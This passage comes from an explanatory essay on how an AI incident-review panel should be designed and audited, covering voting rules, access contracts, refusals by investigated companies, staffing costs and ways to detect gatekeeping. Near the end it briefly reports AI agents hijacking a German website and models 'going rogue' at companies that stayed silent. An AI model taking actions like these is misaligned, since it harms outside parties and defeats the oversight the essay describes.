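The sample panel replaces the conflicted member, and seven people can vote. If the empty seats belong to independents, the three outside members can still open the case. After the review, the three company members and the remaining independent vote to close it. The vote is 4–3, but closing the case takes five votes, so the inquiry continues.

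The result changes if the empty seats belong to the outside groups. Their one remaining member votes yes, the independents hesitate as before, and the case fails 1–6. It would open only if two independents voted yes as well. A low threshold therefore doesn't help much if the empty seats belong to the members most willing to investigate.

Letting alternates fill vacant seats as well as conflicted ones would fix this case, unless a group had stopped naming alternates too. Because closing an inquiry always takes five votes, a panel reduced to four members could not close any, and staff would have to continue even the pointless ones.

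### A company that refuses access

Suppose one company member on the six-seat panel votes against the other company members, and an inquiry opens 4–2. If the company under investigation then declines to hand over its records, the panel has nothing to examine.

The sample panel opens the same case with three votes. If the company has signed the access contract, the panel can go to the arbitrator. The contract should cover at least the three kinds of information that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies as most useful: logs of what the agent did, documentation of and access to the system, and details of the tools the agent used. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act is phasing in duties to log events automatically and keep the logs for some high-risk systems. A contract can require the same of systems the Act does not cover.

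The contract must also protect evidence before the panel hears of a case. If a company took the full 15 days that California's law allows for a report, and the panel then used its own ten days, an inquiry might not open until 25 days after the company discovered the incident. The duty to preserve records should therefore start on the day of discovery.

If the company has never signed, the sample panel is almost as helpless as the six-seat one. It may even reward the company for refusing, because after 30 days without records, independents could conclude that there is nothing to investigate and join the company members in voting 6–3 to close the case. The charter should bar members from closing a case while the company is withholding records, and require the panel to publish what it asked for and did not get.

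Publicity may not be enough, and only a law can compel a company that has agreed to nothing, but that law has to give the power to the right body. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can raise a formal alert about a dangerous model, but compulsory access depends on the European Commission, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australia's government plans a regulator that could penalize companies for refusing independent checks.

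### What the safeguards cost

The three-vote rule takes the most staff time. With the invented probabilities used earlier to compare thresholds, the sample panel would open inquiries into 99% of sound complaints and 26% of unfounded ones, compared with 38% and 1% for the six-seat panel. If 20 of 100 complaints were sound, the sample panel would open about 20 inquiries into sound complaints and 21 into unfounded ones, while the six-seat panel would open about eight and one.

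The sample panel would catch 12 more sound cases but would also conduct about 20 more needless reviews. If each preliminary review took two investigators a month, the 41 reviews would need 82 months of work, or about seven full-time investigators for a year. Automatic openings and any longer inquiries would add to that. A panel with three investigators would soon have a backlog, and a company could benefit from the delay as much as from a refusal.

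Alternates cost less but create a problem with trade secrets. When the panel investigates a company, employees of up to three competitors may be judging it. The company will want to keep its training methods from them and may insist on narrower access terms for everyone. The panel could let only its staff read the raw records and have them write a summary for members. Members would then depend on the staff to notice what mattered, which makes the choice of chief investigator even more important.

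Publishing reasons creates risks for whistleblowers and security. The reasons also take time to write, and companies could use them to sue the panel, so the panel would need insurance and legal advice.

Stricter terms in the access contract may lead fewer companies to join the panel, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stay out. GovAI recommends trying safe-harbor arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. A charter could offer one by keeping prompt reports out of any penalty proceedings, if the relevant regulator agreed. That might attract more companies, but it would also protect a careless company that reported quickly.

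### How to check an existing panel from its records

Someone judging an existing panel can start with five figures. Each can help identify what to look at next, but none proves gatekeeping.

| Figure | Result that suggests gatekeeping | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of complaints opened | Low, even where staff recommended an inquiry | Many weak complaints |
| Time to first vote | Long, or no vote at all | Too few staff |
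| Openings by whose member is the target | Fewer for companies with seats | Less serious incidents, or chance |
| Refusals without reasons | Many, or the same phrase every time | Legal limits on what the panel can publish |
| Cases narrowed in scope | Cuts made at the company's request | Another body is covering the rest |

Knowing that a panel opened inquiries into six of 100 complaints reveals little. If its staff recommended 12 inquiries, the panel refused at least half of them, and those refusals deserve a closer look. Even the refusal rate for staff recommendations can mislead, because staff who expect a refusal may stop recommending inquiries, which would make the panel seem to agree with them more often.

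The average time to a first vote leaves out complaints that never get one. If a panel votes on ten complaints after eight days each and ignores ten others, its average is still eight days. The share of all complaints that received a vote within the deadline, here half, is more useful. But it doesn't show whether members read the file, since a panel could meet every deadline by refusing each complaint on the first day.

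Comparing how often a panel opens inquiries into companies with seats and into other companies comes closest to testing whether it protects its members, but the comparison needs many cases. Suppose a panel opens three of 15 complaints about companies with seats and eight of 20 about other companies. The rates are 20% and 40%, but if the panel treated both groups alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 19% of the time. With ten times as many complaints and the same rates, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap, but an AI panel may need years to collect that many.

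Looking at individual votes can help sooner. If, over 30 cases, company members never vote to investigate another company, they may be protecting one another or may think the panel pursues trivial complaints. Reading the cases they rejected is the only way to tell.

Written reasons also need to be read, not just counted, because a panel can use the same sentence for every refusal. A panel can also hide disagreement by publishing a single agreed statement. Tucker and colleagues criticized the UN panel for this, since its report presented a broad consensus and noted only that no member endorsed every point. The records should show each member's vote and any dissent. Even then, a reader cannot check whether a plausible reason is true without the underlying file.

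To find narrowed cases, a reader can compare the original complaint with the final terms of the inquiry and list which questions were dropped, who asked for each change and when. Counting the dropped questions is not enough, because losing one question out of eight is not minor if it was about how the company had trained the model, a subject that OpenAI's agreement kept out of the Hugging Face inquiry. The comparison also misses complaints that people wrote narrowly from the start because they expected resistance.

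A panel's records don't include incidents that nobody reported to it. KQED observed that no one in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had gone rogue at companies that kept quiet about it. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, and the public learned of it only when Reuters reported it in September. A panel that opened an inquiry into every complaint it received that summer might still have known nothing about the German case.

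An independent list of incidents would help show how many the panel has missed. About 400 scientists from 34 countries have called for a body that would register and publish significant AI safety incidents, according to the Hungarian outlet Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). A reader could compare such a register with the panel's own list, using the method by which biologists estimate animal populations. Suppose the panel knows of 20 incidents, the register has 15, and six appear on both. The panel then knows of six of the register's 15 incidents, or 40%. If it knows of the same share of all incidents, there were about 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The two lists together contain 29, so about 21 are on neither.

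The estimate is probably too low because the method assumes that the two lists pick up incidents independently, but both will include a spectacular break-in and miss a failure that a company keeps to itself.
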